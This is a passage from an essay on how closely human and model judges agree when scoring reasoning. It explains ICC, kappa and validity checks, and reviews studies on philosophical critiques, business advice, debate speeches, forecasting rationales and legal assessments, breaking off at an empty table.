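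The consistency ICC is also stricter than a rank correlation. It equals 1 only if the judges' scores differ by a constant. A fourth judge who gave the models 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would have a perfect rank correlation with Judge 1 but a consistency ICC of 0.80, because the gaps between the fourth judge's scores would be twice as large as Judge 1's.

Many papers don't report enough for readers to tell which kind of agreement was measured. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* reviewed questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care. Of 29 studies with continuous scores, 18 used a correlation, which misses any constant shift between two sets of scores. None of the studies that used an ICC stated which version.

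### One judge or the average of several

Panels usually report the average of their judges' scores, and an average is more reliable than a typical judge. Some judges will score an answer too high and others too low, and if their errors are independent they partly cancel out. The real differences between models remain. For the average of k judges who all score every model, the absolute-agreement ICC becomes

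M / [M + (J + E)/k]

Suppose J and E together are twice as large as M. One judge's scores then have a reliability of 0.33, the average of three judges has 0.60 and the average of ten has 0.83. The judges agree with each other no more than before. The two kinds of figure describe different things, and ten people who often disagree can still produce a dependable average. (The Spearman–Brown formula makes the same conversion from one judge to several.)

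A single rater can be much less reliable than the average of many raters. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265. The first figure measures absolute agreement and the second measures consistency, but this difference hardly matters with so many raters.

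Reporting only the average's reliability of 0.99 would encourage readers to hire one judge and expect near-perfect scores, while reporting only the single-judge figure of 0.31 would make a very dependable average look worthless. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise researchers to match the figure to the way they will use the scores. If three judges will score each model and the evaluator will publish the average, the relevant figure is the reliability of a three-judge average. The single-judge figure is still worth printing next to it, because another evaluator may only be able to afford one judge.

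### Verbal labels and cut-offs

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. The best-known labels come from Landis and Koch (1977). *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* calls a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. On this scale, the judges' agreement was fair on one of the two sets of 50 answers and substantial on the other, although they disagreed about eight answers in each.

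Landis and Koch presented no evidence for these boundaries and called them "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent wording for one example, in which two neurologists classified patients in Winnipeg and New Orleans by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on only 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The example doesn't show what kappa a panel on moral philosophy should reach.

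Krippendorff's alpha has a stricter convention. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. For the ICC, Koo and Li, writing in a chiropractic journal, call values below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They offer these ranges as a rule of thumb for studies with at least 30 varied subjects and three raters, and say that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability.

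Other papers use different cutoffs. *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography* uses a scale on which any ICC above 0.75 is "excellent", while Koo and Li would rate an ICC of 0.76 as "good". Some papers misreport Koo and Li's cutoffs. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, for example, gives them as 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75.

Even a universally accepted scale wouldn't transfer between tasks, because the coefficients depend on what the judges are scoring. Kappa falls when nearly all the answers are sound, and the ICC falls when the models are similar. Suppose a panel's error variance is 1. If the models differ widely, with a variance of 4, the ICC is 0.80. If the same panel scores five leading models of nearly equal quality, with a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.33. The lower ICC means the panel can't reliably rank those five models, but the judges' errors are no larger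 than before.

The required level of agreement also depends on the decision. Noisy scores are good enough for a developer who wants a rough idea of whether a new version has got much worse. But if the developer plans to announce that its model reasons better than a rival's, and the two are half a point apart, a "substantial" kappa won't show whether the lead is real. It would be more useful to know how often a new panel of judges would reverse the ranking.

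### How uncertain the coefficient is

Every coefficient is an estimate from a limited set of answers. For Cohen's kappa with n answers, the University of York gives the approximate standard error as

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n] / (1 − pₑ)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of kappa. For the 50 evenly split answers, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.88. For the lopsided set it runs from −0.24 to 0.72, so those answers are compatible with agreement worse than chance and with agreement that Landis and Koch would call substantial. Halving the width of either interval would take about 200 answers.

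Koo and Li want researchers to judge reliability by the whole confidence interval, not just the ICC estimate. In their made-up example with three raters and 30 subjects, the ICC is 0.93 but its interval runs from 0.88 to 0.97, so they call the reliability "good to excellent".

The formula for kappa's confidence interval treats the 50 answers as independent. If five models each gave ten of the answers, and the judges keep disagreeing about the same model's habits, the true uncertainty is larger. The interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of judges. Fifty answers may give a good estimate of how well these two judges agree, but another two might agree much less.

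A significance test can't replace a confidence interval. In a study that the York notes use to illustrate Fleiss' kappa, ten analysts classified 40 statements from recorded family discussions as "adult", "parent" or "child". Kappa was 0.43, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value shows only that the analysts agreed more than they would have by chance, which is a very low standard for trained analysts.

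### A judge's agreement with their own earlier scores

Two judges may disagree because they have different standards, or because neither scores consistently. To tell these apart, an evaluator can ask each judge to score the same answers twice and apply the usual coefficients to that judge's two sets of scores. Koo and Li recommend the absolute-agreement ICC for this, since a judge who gives an answer 8 in March and 6 in May has changed their scoring even if they still rank the answers in the same order.

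Evaluators rarely collect data on whether human raters agree with themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that existing benchmarks for generated text contain no such data, and cite a survey in which only 18% of 135 papers analysed agreement at all.

One study tested model judges rather than human ones, running three open-weight models three times each with identical instructions. When the models labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with an article, agreement across the runs (alpha) ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Newer and larger models may vary less between runs.

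An evaluator can make a model judge agree with itself perfectly by switching off the randomness in how it generates text, but the judge may then make the same mistakes every time. In the summary task, each model was slightly less accurate against human labels with the randomness off than in an ordinary single run. A majority vote over three ordinary runs was more accurate than either.

People are harder to retest. A judge who rescores an answer the next day may remember the first score, which inflates the agreement. After six months, the judge may have read more philosophy and changed their mind for good reasons. A delay of a few weeks, with old answers mixed among new ones, is a reasonable compromise. If the judge rescores a live session from its transcript, a changed score could come from the passage of time or from reading instead of listening. Having the judge score the transcript twice,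 some weeks apart, would show how much change to expect from time alone.

Some of a judge's inconsistency may come from the rubric. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied ratings where more than one answer is reasonable. Forcing raters to choose one hides this, and people and models may choose differently. In a test on toxic comments, the model judge that ranked best against forced choices was 30% worse than another at matching human decisions once raters could mark every reasonable label. That other judge had ranked second to last under forced choice. Likewise, a philosopher who gives an objection 6 one month and 7 the next may have thought both scores fair each time. Evaluators could check by asking judges for the range of scores they would accept.

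Self-agreement also limits how closely two judges can agree with each other. If each judge's two sets of scores correlate at 0.7, and the judges' errors are independent, their scores can't be expected to correlate with each other above 0.7. If the correlation between the judges is 0.5, much of the shortfall from perfect agreement comes from inconsistent scoring, and more time per answer or a clearer rubric might help. But if each judge's two sets of scores correlate at 0.95 and the correlation between the judges is still only 0.5, they have stable but different views of good reasoning. More time won't fix that, and the evaluator has to decide whether the rubric should favour one view or the panel should include both.

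## How closely judges agree about reasoning

The dataset that contains the Aunt Dahlia argument also records how closely people agree when they score philosophical reasoning. Cooper and colleagues collected 442 texts that take a position on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and 951 critiques of those texts. They adapted the positions from books, blogs, students' philosophy coursework and other sources. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

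Six people gave 1,458 ratings, but Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Caspar Oesterheld gave 211 ratings, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. The dataset therefore mainly records one person's judgement, and the evidence on agreement comes from the critiques that more than one person rated, of which there are at most 507. Some ratings took more than half an hour, according to the announcement of the first version, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*.

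### What the scores mean

The rubric defines its two main scores, centrality and strength, as changes in belief. Suppose a position is that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true. Z then has a 75% chance. If X turned out to be false, the chance of Z would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique that attacks X has a centrality of about 1/3, however well argued it is. Strength is the fraction by which a reader should lower their belief in the attacked claim. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5. The product of the two scores is then 1/6, which is also the proportional fall in the chance of Z, from 75% to 62.5%.

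Raters start the overall score from that product and then adjust it. Insight and good writing might lift a 0.5 to a 0.6, while a perfect refutation in a muddled text full of errors might get only 0.5. The rubric also has rules for some cases that raters might dispute. If a position has two equally plausible readings and a critique refutes only one of them, the critique gets a very low score. A critique also gets little credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning anyone who held the position would obviously already know it.

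The table gives the overall scores for five critiques, from lowest to highest.

| Position | Critique | Overall scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt Dahlia's beliefs bridge "is" and "ought" | The first premise contains an "ought" | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Same | The second premise contains an "ought" | 0.95, 1, 1 | 0.05 |
| Approval voting is a good system | Voters still have to think strategically | 0.27, 0.29, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.08 |
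| Lack of money doesn't reduce freedom | People in the same condition should be equally free | 0.35, 0.70, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.43 |
| The state should mix ethnic groups in every district | People have a right to choose where they live | 0.13, 0.40, 0.45, 0.70 | 0.57 |

All three raters gave the mistaken objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument full marks for centrality, because it would destroy the argument if it were true. They gave it between 0 and 0.1 for strength. They gave the correct objection full marks for both.

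On approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, the raters agreed less than their overall scores suggest. Their strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but the rater who gave the 0.94 also gave one of the two lowest centrality scores, so the differences partly cancelled out in the overall scores.

To measure how far apart two raters are on a critique, Cooper and colleagues take a weighted average of the gaps between their scores:

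difference = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the size of the gap on that score, and "dead weight" means padding. If the rater who serves as the standard finds a critique very unclear, only the overall and clarity scores count. The weights add up to 1, so a difference of 0.1 is like one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Any two raters differ by at most 0.07 on the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia, but by as much as 0.40 on the critique about freedom.

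Oesterheld's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139 over 209 critiques, Nguyen's by 0.151 over 103, and Kastner's by 0.159 over 127. These differences are equivalent to about a point and a half on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings from GPT-5, the best model tested at the time, differed from Cooper's by about 0.2 on the same critiques.

These figures don't correct for chance and make agreement look slightly better than it was. In all five examples, every rater gave identical scores for dead weight and single issue, which are easy to judge. The critiques also had a low average score, just over 0.3. Someone who gave every critique that score without reading it would have had a lower squared error than all but a few of the leading models. A small difference is therefore good evidence of shared judgement only if it is well below what such a person would get.

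### Eight hours of discussion

Cooper and colleagues also tested agreement on a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all of them, Gloor rated the first 43 and Finnveden the first 23. At first, no rater saw the others' scores. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, with some further discussion in writing. The meetings took eight or nine minutes per critique, about as long as rating a short one. The instructions were to change a score only for a reason to do with the argument itself, not because others disagreed.

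The raters' initial scores differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater, and their final scores by 0.058 to 0.069. The final figures measure agreement after discussion, not independent agreement. Each rater's own score is also part of the average.

Emery Cooper also double-checked most of her scores before she saw anyone else's. The gap between her scores and the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, so most of her movement towards the group's view happened before the group met. She could look at model judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt they helped very little compared with checking again. Part of the gain may have come from changes to the rubric, because she had first rated many of these critiques under earlier versions.

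Most of the large initial disagreements arose because judges read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Some were about substance, such as whether a line of argument was basically right. Large gaps in correctness scores were usually easy to settle, because a judge had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong.

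After discussion, any two raters' scores were within 0.3 of each other in the vast majority of cases where they had initially disagreed widely. On one critique, the raters held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct but still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is only one case, but it is the kind of evidence needed to show that people can judge an argument without first agreeing on its conclusion.

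Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters read a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

Another case involved the critique of the position that poverty doesn't make anyone less free, since only outside interference can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government had their legs removed at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so it seems odd to call one free to walk and the other unfree. The raters disagreed about how compelling this intuition was.

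The third was about the proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Someone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it overrides people's choices, so the position might already take this objection into account. But the position never mentions choice, and a reader could fairly say that the critique raises a value missing from it.

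### The larger edition

The dataset has grown since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), with 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and fewer than half can have a second rating. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes LMCA as 287 positions with 763 human-written critiques, which are probably a subset. That paper scores models by how close they come to one reference rater, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model fine-tuned on the expert ratings. Both uses depend on other qualified people giving roughly the same scores.

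The way of reporting agreement has also changed. Epoch AI reports a model's LMCA score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The dataset's creators estimate that the best possible score is about 85. Even a model that judged every argument perfectly wouldn't reach 100, because it wouldn't copy the errors in the human ratings.

This ceiling is higher than the expected agreement between two people. If the errors in the human ratings are random, the ceiling is the square root of the ratings' reliability. A ceiling of 0.85 therefore implies a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85), which is also the expected correlation between two independent sets of ratings of this quality. The perfect judge's correlation with the human ratings is higher because only the human ratings contain errors.

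The estimate for all 1,461 arguments is based on about 50 that four to six people rated independently. The correlation of 0.85 and the average difference of 0.139 are different measures, so comparing them can't show whether agreement improved between the editions.

### Managers, annotators and debate audiences

Agreement on other panels has been both much weaker and much stronger. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, asked 16 practising managers to score a model's advice on ten business decisions. In one scenario, a company's AI companion helps lonely people but makes some of them emotionally dependent, and the model has to choose between expanding fast, adding limits and warnings, and requiring medical oversight. The managers scored each piece of advice from 1 to 5 on four criteria: how well it respected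 the stated constraints, how far they agreed with it, how easily someone could act on it and how well the model justified it.

The average rank correlation across the 120 possible pairs of the 16 managers was 0.158, though one pair reached 0.88. At first glance, experienced managers hardly agree about what good advice is.

But the managers' average score was 4.58 out of 5, which leaves little room to rank the pieces. If they gave only fours and fives, 58% of the scores would have to be fives. Two managers scoring at random in those proportions would match about half the time and never differ by more than one point, yet their rank correlation would be about zero. The panel gave a developer a fairly uniform answer on whether the advice was acceptable, but ranking the ten pieces would have required many more managers.

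Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare the figure of 0.158 with the correlation of 0.715 between a model judge and the managers' average score. This comparison favours the model judge, because an average of 16 people contains much less noise than one person's scores. If rank correlations behave like ordinary ones, a typical manager would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, which is closer to the model judge's 0.715 but still below it.

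In the same study, three academics with doctorates in business administration made a different kind of judgement. They read 15 of the scenarios, classified each decision as strategic, tactical or operational, and identified which types of ambiguity the researchers had planted in each scenario. They agreed 82% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73. They had categories to apply, and the researchers knew the intended answers.

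*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports nearly perfect agreement. Nine annotators scored 300 answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.967, and the lowest was 0.939.

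The study also reports an ICC of 0.996 for the average of all nine annotators. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to about 0.965 for a single annotator, so on this material one person's scores would have been almost as reliable as the average of nine. Because this ICC measures absolute agreement, the high value also means the annotators were about equally strict.

That number is a poor basis for planning a panel on ethics. Two fifths of the questions were about facts or mathematics, where an answer is often either right or wrong, and a model this small probably gave many answers that failed completely. Judges can agree that gibberish deserves 5 out of 100 without agreeing whether an objection has a strength of 0.4 or 0.7. Even so, correlations above 0.9 between every pair of judges are surprising on a 101-point scale, and it would be good to see another group reproduce them.

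Debate speeches are closer to philosophy. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) analysed 631 opening speeches, averaging 614 words, that IBM had collected to test its debating system, Project Debater. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and computer systems produced the rest, sometimes by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen crowd annotators, recruited to do small tasks, scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

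Sternlicht and colleagues used weighted kappa to measure agreement within pairs of annotators who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches. They then replaced one member of each pair with a model judge. Some models, including the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, agreed with the remaining annotator more than the original partner had, so the annotators' agreement with each other can't have been close to perfect.

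The table puts the cases together. The last column doesn't rank them, because each row uses a different statistic.

| Study | Material | Judges | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 52 critiques | 4 to 6 colleagues | 0 to 1, seven scores | Initial scores 0.081 to 0.127 from the final average |
| Ozturk Birim and colleagues | 10 pieces of business advice | 16 managers | 1 to 5, four scores | Average rank correlation 0.158 |
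| Tiwari | 300 answers from GPT-2 | 9 annotators | 0 to 100, one score | Average correlation 0.967 |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | 631 debate speeches | 15 people per speech | 1 to 5, one score | Weighted kappa below that of some person–model pairs |

Judges should find it easier to agree about mathematical proofs than about any of these, apart from the plainly right or wrong answers in Tiwari's study, because a marker can point to the gap in a proof. Markers may still disagree about how many marks to deduct for a gap, or whether a missing step was obvious enough to leave out. A marking scheme can settle the first question by listing deductions in advance. The second is harder to settle with a rule, and is much like the philosophers' question of how much detail a refutation needs.

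### Why some panels agree more than others

Part of the spread in correlations comes from the answers being judged, because the same judges get a lower correlation when the answers are closer in quality. Tiwari's annotators would have had a much lower correlation if the 300 answers had all been about equally good.

The managers' low correlation may have a similar explanation, since nearly all the advice got high marks. The advice can't all have been equally good, though, because the model judge's scores and the managers' average scores put the ten pieces in nearly the same order on respecting constraints and on justification, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The differences barely showed in individual managers' scores.

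The range of quality in the philosophical dataset could have made agreement easier. The long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote were almost always strong, while the models' critiques were more often weak. The raters didn't see the source, but they could often tell when a model had written a critique. Two raters who distrusted anything that sounded like a model would agree more often, even if they hadn't followed the argument.

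The panels also had different instructions. The debate annotators had one sentence to agree or disagree with, and each had to decide whether a good opening speech needs strong arguments, a clear structure or a persuasive tone. Cooper and colleagues' raters had several pages of definitions and examples. A detailed rubric very likely helps, but these studies can't show how much, because the judges and the material also differed. To find out, an evaluator could give half of a panel the full rubric and the other half a single sentence, and have both score the same arguments.

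Experience of working together probably affects agreement too. Four of Cooper and colleagues' raters are now listed at the same organisation, Redwood Research, and all four co-wrote the paper that sets out the rubric. They also discussed large disagreements as the dataset grew, so by the later critiques each knew a lot about how the others judged. A rater might therefore have been able to guess another's score on a new critique without seeing it.

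Researchers sometimes choose judges because they agree with each other. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) uses ratings from three experts whom Wachsmuth and colleagues had picked from a pool of seven, based on their agreement in a pilot study. Seven people can form 35 groups of three, and a group picked for its agreement will usually agree more than a typical one. Selecting judges this way is reasonable for getting consistent labels but poor for finding out whether experts agree, since it may exclude the people with unusual views.

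The remaining causes of disagreement lie in the arguments themselves. Cooper and colleagues think interpretation is perhaps the biggest source of disagreements that are hard to resolve. One position in their dataset is a blog post by Oesterheld himself, and there was still debate about what it concluded. A critique of pragmatism misses the main point if the post concludes only that a certain topic still matters to people with pragmatist views, but it is much more central if the post also argues that pragmatism is compelling.

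Judges also differ in what they assume the reader knows. In one example, the position is that selecting for a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique of it relies on a person-affecting view, roughly the view that an act can only be bad if it is bad for somebody. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers know of several arguments against it. The critique deserves a fairly high score if judges go by first impressions and a lower one if they consider those arguments. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance these two approaches but didn't always agree on how. A rubric that specified which background arguments to consider could reduce this kind of disagreement.

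Judges may also disagree about how to score model-written critiques. A model sometimes makes a correct point, apparently by accident, and then writes several sentences that show it hasn't understood the point. One judge may credit the point as written, while another may not want to reward an accident. Evaluators who want useful objections can credit the point, but those who want to measure reasoning have a good case for counting the confusion against the model.

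Better instructions won't remove a disagreement about the two people without legs. A judge who thinks freedom is about how others treat us will find the example weaker than one who thinks it is about what we can do. Cooper and colleagues tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive, but they say their own intuitions still affected their scores. They found this a much smaller cause of disagreement than interpretation, and note that other raters might have given a different result. A panel with a wider mix of philosophical views could easily give one. An evaluator who avoided the disagreement by appointing only like-minded judges would not learn that the argument divides people.

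### Agreement in a live session

All of these judges scored finished work and couldn't question whoever had produced it. Competitive debates are closer to a live session. Cooper and colleagues took 18 of their positions from DebateBench, a dataset of debate transcripts with the competition judges' ratings of individual speeches. But if the judges confer before finalizing their ratings, the ratings can't show how well they would have agreed independently.

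Judges would probably agree less in a live session. Emery Cooper's scores moved more than a third of the way to the group's eventual average when she rechecked them, and a live judge has no time to recheck. A judge who can't reread the text is also more likely to misjudge what share of the claims was correct.

Follow-up questions might help judges agree if many of their disagreements come from different readings of a text, because a judge can ask the model which reading it meant. A question such as "Is that your main conclusion, or only a step towards it?" could have shortened the argument about Oesterheld's blog post. Asking a model to explain a point it may have made by accident could show the whole panel whether the model understands it. But the replies also give judges more to interpret, and after a long exchange two judges may disagree about what the model finally claimed.

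An evaluator could measure the net effect of live scoring on agreement with six judges. Three would attend the session and score the model live, and the other three would score the full transcript at their own pace. Nobody would discuss the scores until all six had finished. Each group gives only three pairs of judges per session, so the evaluator would need many sessions. Swapping judges between groups would keep one unusually harsh judge from deciding the result. If the live judges agreed less, lack of time would be a likely cause, because both groups had the same words to judge.

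## Whether the scores track good reasoning

Judges can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose three judges all score answers by how sure the model sounds. They judge confidence similarly, so their scores nearly match and alpha is 0.9. If confident answers are no better argued than hesitant ones, those scores contain no information about reasoning. Adding more judges who score this way would only measure confidence more precisely.

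Scores have *validity* here if they measure the quality of the reasoning. Validity requires some agreement among the judges, because scores that are pure noise can't track anything. But high agreement only shows that the judges are responding to the same feature of the answers. An evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel to find out which feature.

### Tests without an answer key

Later outcomes are one source of evidence on whether the scores track good reasoning. Judges can score the reasoning behind forecasts today, and the evaluator can check in a year whether the forecasts whose reasoning scored best were more accurate. This also works for some legal and medical questions, but not for philosophy.

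An evaluator can avoid the wait by planting an error in one step of a sound argument and checking whether the judges notice it or lower their scores. Because the evaluator knows where the error is, this can work in philosophy, at least for errors that are clear once someone points them out.

An evaluator can also compare experts with lay judges. If philosophers and lay judges give the same scores, even to answers with flaws that only a philosopher should spot, the philosophers are probably reacting to something anyone can see, such as fluency. A difference between the groups is harder to interpret, because it could come from the experts' knowledge or from fashions in their field.

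Finally, the evaluator can change the wording of an answer but keep the argument. One group of judges reads a plain version and another reads a longer, more polished one. If the polished version scores two points higher, those two points come from the style. It is easy to change the argument by accident, though. Replacing "probably" with "certainly" makes the tone more confident, but it also strengthens the claim, so judges would be right to score it differently.

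### Forecasters' ratings of other forecasters

One test of reasoning scores against later outcomes comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for events and could add a written rationale. In the last season, the organisers showed some of these rationales, without the probabilities, to other forecasters who had already forecast the same questions. These raters scored how useful each rationale was from 1 to 5. They used a checklist from the tournament's training, which covered habits such as comparing the case with similar past cases and considering other perspectives.

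*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 58,104 of these ratings, on 5,190 rationales for 87 yes-or-no questions. It measured each forecast's accuracy by its squared error. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the error is 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). The crowd's forecast is the median of the preceding forecasts. If that was 60%, the crowd's error is 0.16, so the forecaster beat the crowd by 0.12.

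The raters agreed only modestly. Among the 850 pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24 and the average correlation was 0.33. When the researchers grouped the ratings into two categories (3 or below, and above 3), pairs agreed 68.6% of the time.

The average rating of a rationale had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast. Disagreement between raters can't explain much of the weak correlation. Each rationale had about 11 ratings on average, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts a correlation of 0.33 between single raters into a reliability of about 0.85 for an average of 11. The average ratings were therefore fairly reliable, but they mostly measured something other than accuracy.

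Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score every rationale for 60 features, such as whether it relied on facts, gut feeling or statistics. Ratings rose with reliance on facts (a correlation of 0.64) and with length (0.62 for the square root of the word count), but length had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

The raters mostly favoured the right features but gave them the wrong weights. They tended to mark down rationales based on gut feeling or a search for only confirming evidence, and those forecasts did tend to be worse. But when the researchers used all the common features together to predict the ratings, length got the largest weight. When they used the same features to predict accuracy, the largest weight was a negative one for extreme confidence, meaning statements that an event definitely will or won't happen. The raters barely penalised such statements.

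A score built from GPT-4o's features had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the same rationales, three times the correlation for the human ratings. This comparison is unfair to the raters, because they were judging usefulness, while the researchers had fitted the score to predict accuracy in earlier seasons. GPT-4o was also given the forecast probability, so it could check whether the rationale matched the forecast. The raters had no way to check this, and it was the feature with the largest positive weight in the main analysis. The tournament also ended long before GPT-4o's training did, so the training data may have included the outcomes of some events.

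The researchers repeated the comparison on 42,809 rationales from a newer experiment, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. People rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly above the 0.16 for the model's score. The questions, the forecasters and the form of the forecasts also differed from the earlier experiment, so it isn't clear that the simpler rating instruction changed the result. This time, length was the best single predictor of people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.53.

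The study has no rewording test, and these correlations with length are the closest it comes to one. A longer rationale may contain more arguments, not just more words. To measure how much judges reward padding, an evaluator has to add padding to rationales and compare the scores with and without it.

### Law students and the Strasbourg court

In law, the later outcome is a court's judgment. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases, all about Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression. The model had to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation.

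The model did the task in three settings. In the first, it received no advice on how to reason. In the second, it received a legal expert's step-by-step instructions to check whether the state interfered with expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. In the third, it received the court's official guide to Article 10 and generated its own steps from it.

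Three senior law students scored the results independently. For each case, they read the facts, the court's own assessment and the model's answers from two of the settings. They marked whether each of the four steps was present and scored how comprehensive it was against the court's version, from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. They also scored the whole answer from 1 to 5 for conciseness. They scored 60 answers, covering 22 cases.

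| Setting | Comprehensiveness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always predicting a violation | – | 77% |

The expert's steps produced the best-rated reasoning, but the predictions were no better than those of a rule that ignores the facts. Across the 60 answers, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08 (p = 0.55). The average score was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong.

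The study is too small to rule out a link. With 60 answers, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.08 runs from about −0.18 to 0.33, and it should be wider because several answers concern the same case. At the accuracy rates in the table, only about 13 of the predictions were wrong. The students' scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, which is partly why their chance-corrected agreement on comprehensiveness was only 0.09, although 87% of their scores were within a point of each other. Such a narrow spread would tend to make any link harder to detect.

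The expert's instructions also contain a mistake as printed in the paper's appendix. The final step is to predict a violation if the interference *was* necessary, when it should be if the interference was *not* necessary. GPT-5.4 would have got most of the cases wrong if it had followed that wording, so either it ignored the mistake or the mistake is only in the appendix. If it did receive that text, some of its predictions may have contradicted its reasoning only because of the mistake.

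### Bad ratings or bad luck

These correlations may be weak because the judges reward length, coverage or a familiar structure, and overlook the parts of the reasoning that make a prediction accurate. They may also be weak because a well-reasoned prediction can still turn out wrong. A forecaster who has excellent reasons for giving an event a 10% chance will still seem wrong about one time in ten, when the event happens.

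Raina and colleagues favour the second explanation for law. They argue that sound legal reasoning matters more than predicting the result, and that a wrong prediction may come from real ambiguity or missing information. One of their cases supports both explanations. A Turkish prison had withheld internet printouts from an inmate, who said they included exercises for his injured ankle. The court accepted that the interference was lawful because neither side disputed it, but the model hadn't been given that information, so its doubts about lawfulness were not simply bad reasoning. However, the model also made a reasoning error that doesn't depend on what the court decided. When following the expert's steps, it wrote that the evidence strongly supported a finding of unlawfulness, but went on to the next step instead of concluding that there was a violation.

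Evaluators can partly separate the explanations by averaging over many predictions, which reduces the effect of luck but not of bad judging. Among 141 forecasters in the tournament with at least ten rated rationales each, Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between average rationale rating and overall accuracy. The correlation for single forecasts was only 0.07, so luck accounted for much of that weakness. Some of the 0.40 may reflect diligence, however, because the measure of overall accuracy rewards people who keep updating their forecasts, and those people may also write the long rationales that raters like.

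Both explanations are partly right for forecasting. The raters could pick out better forecasters over many attempts, but they also gave too much credit for length. We can't tell from the court study which explanation matters more in law. A panel that judges ethics could at least test its judges on forecasts first, to see whether they overrate length. Failing that test would be a good reason to worry, though passing it would be only weak evidence that they can judge moral arguments.

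### Planted errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long solutions in which experts had identified the errors. Some errors were planted. For one dataset, GPT-4 put bugs into working programs, and the researchers kept only the programs that then failed a test. Models had made other errors on their own, such as mistakes in medical answers.

The table shows how often other experts marked a flawed item as flawed, and how often they described the same error as the reference experts did. A model judge decided whether two descriptions matched. Lojban is an invented language with strict grammatical rules.

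| Material | Marked as flawed | Described the same error |
|---|---|---|
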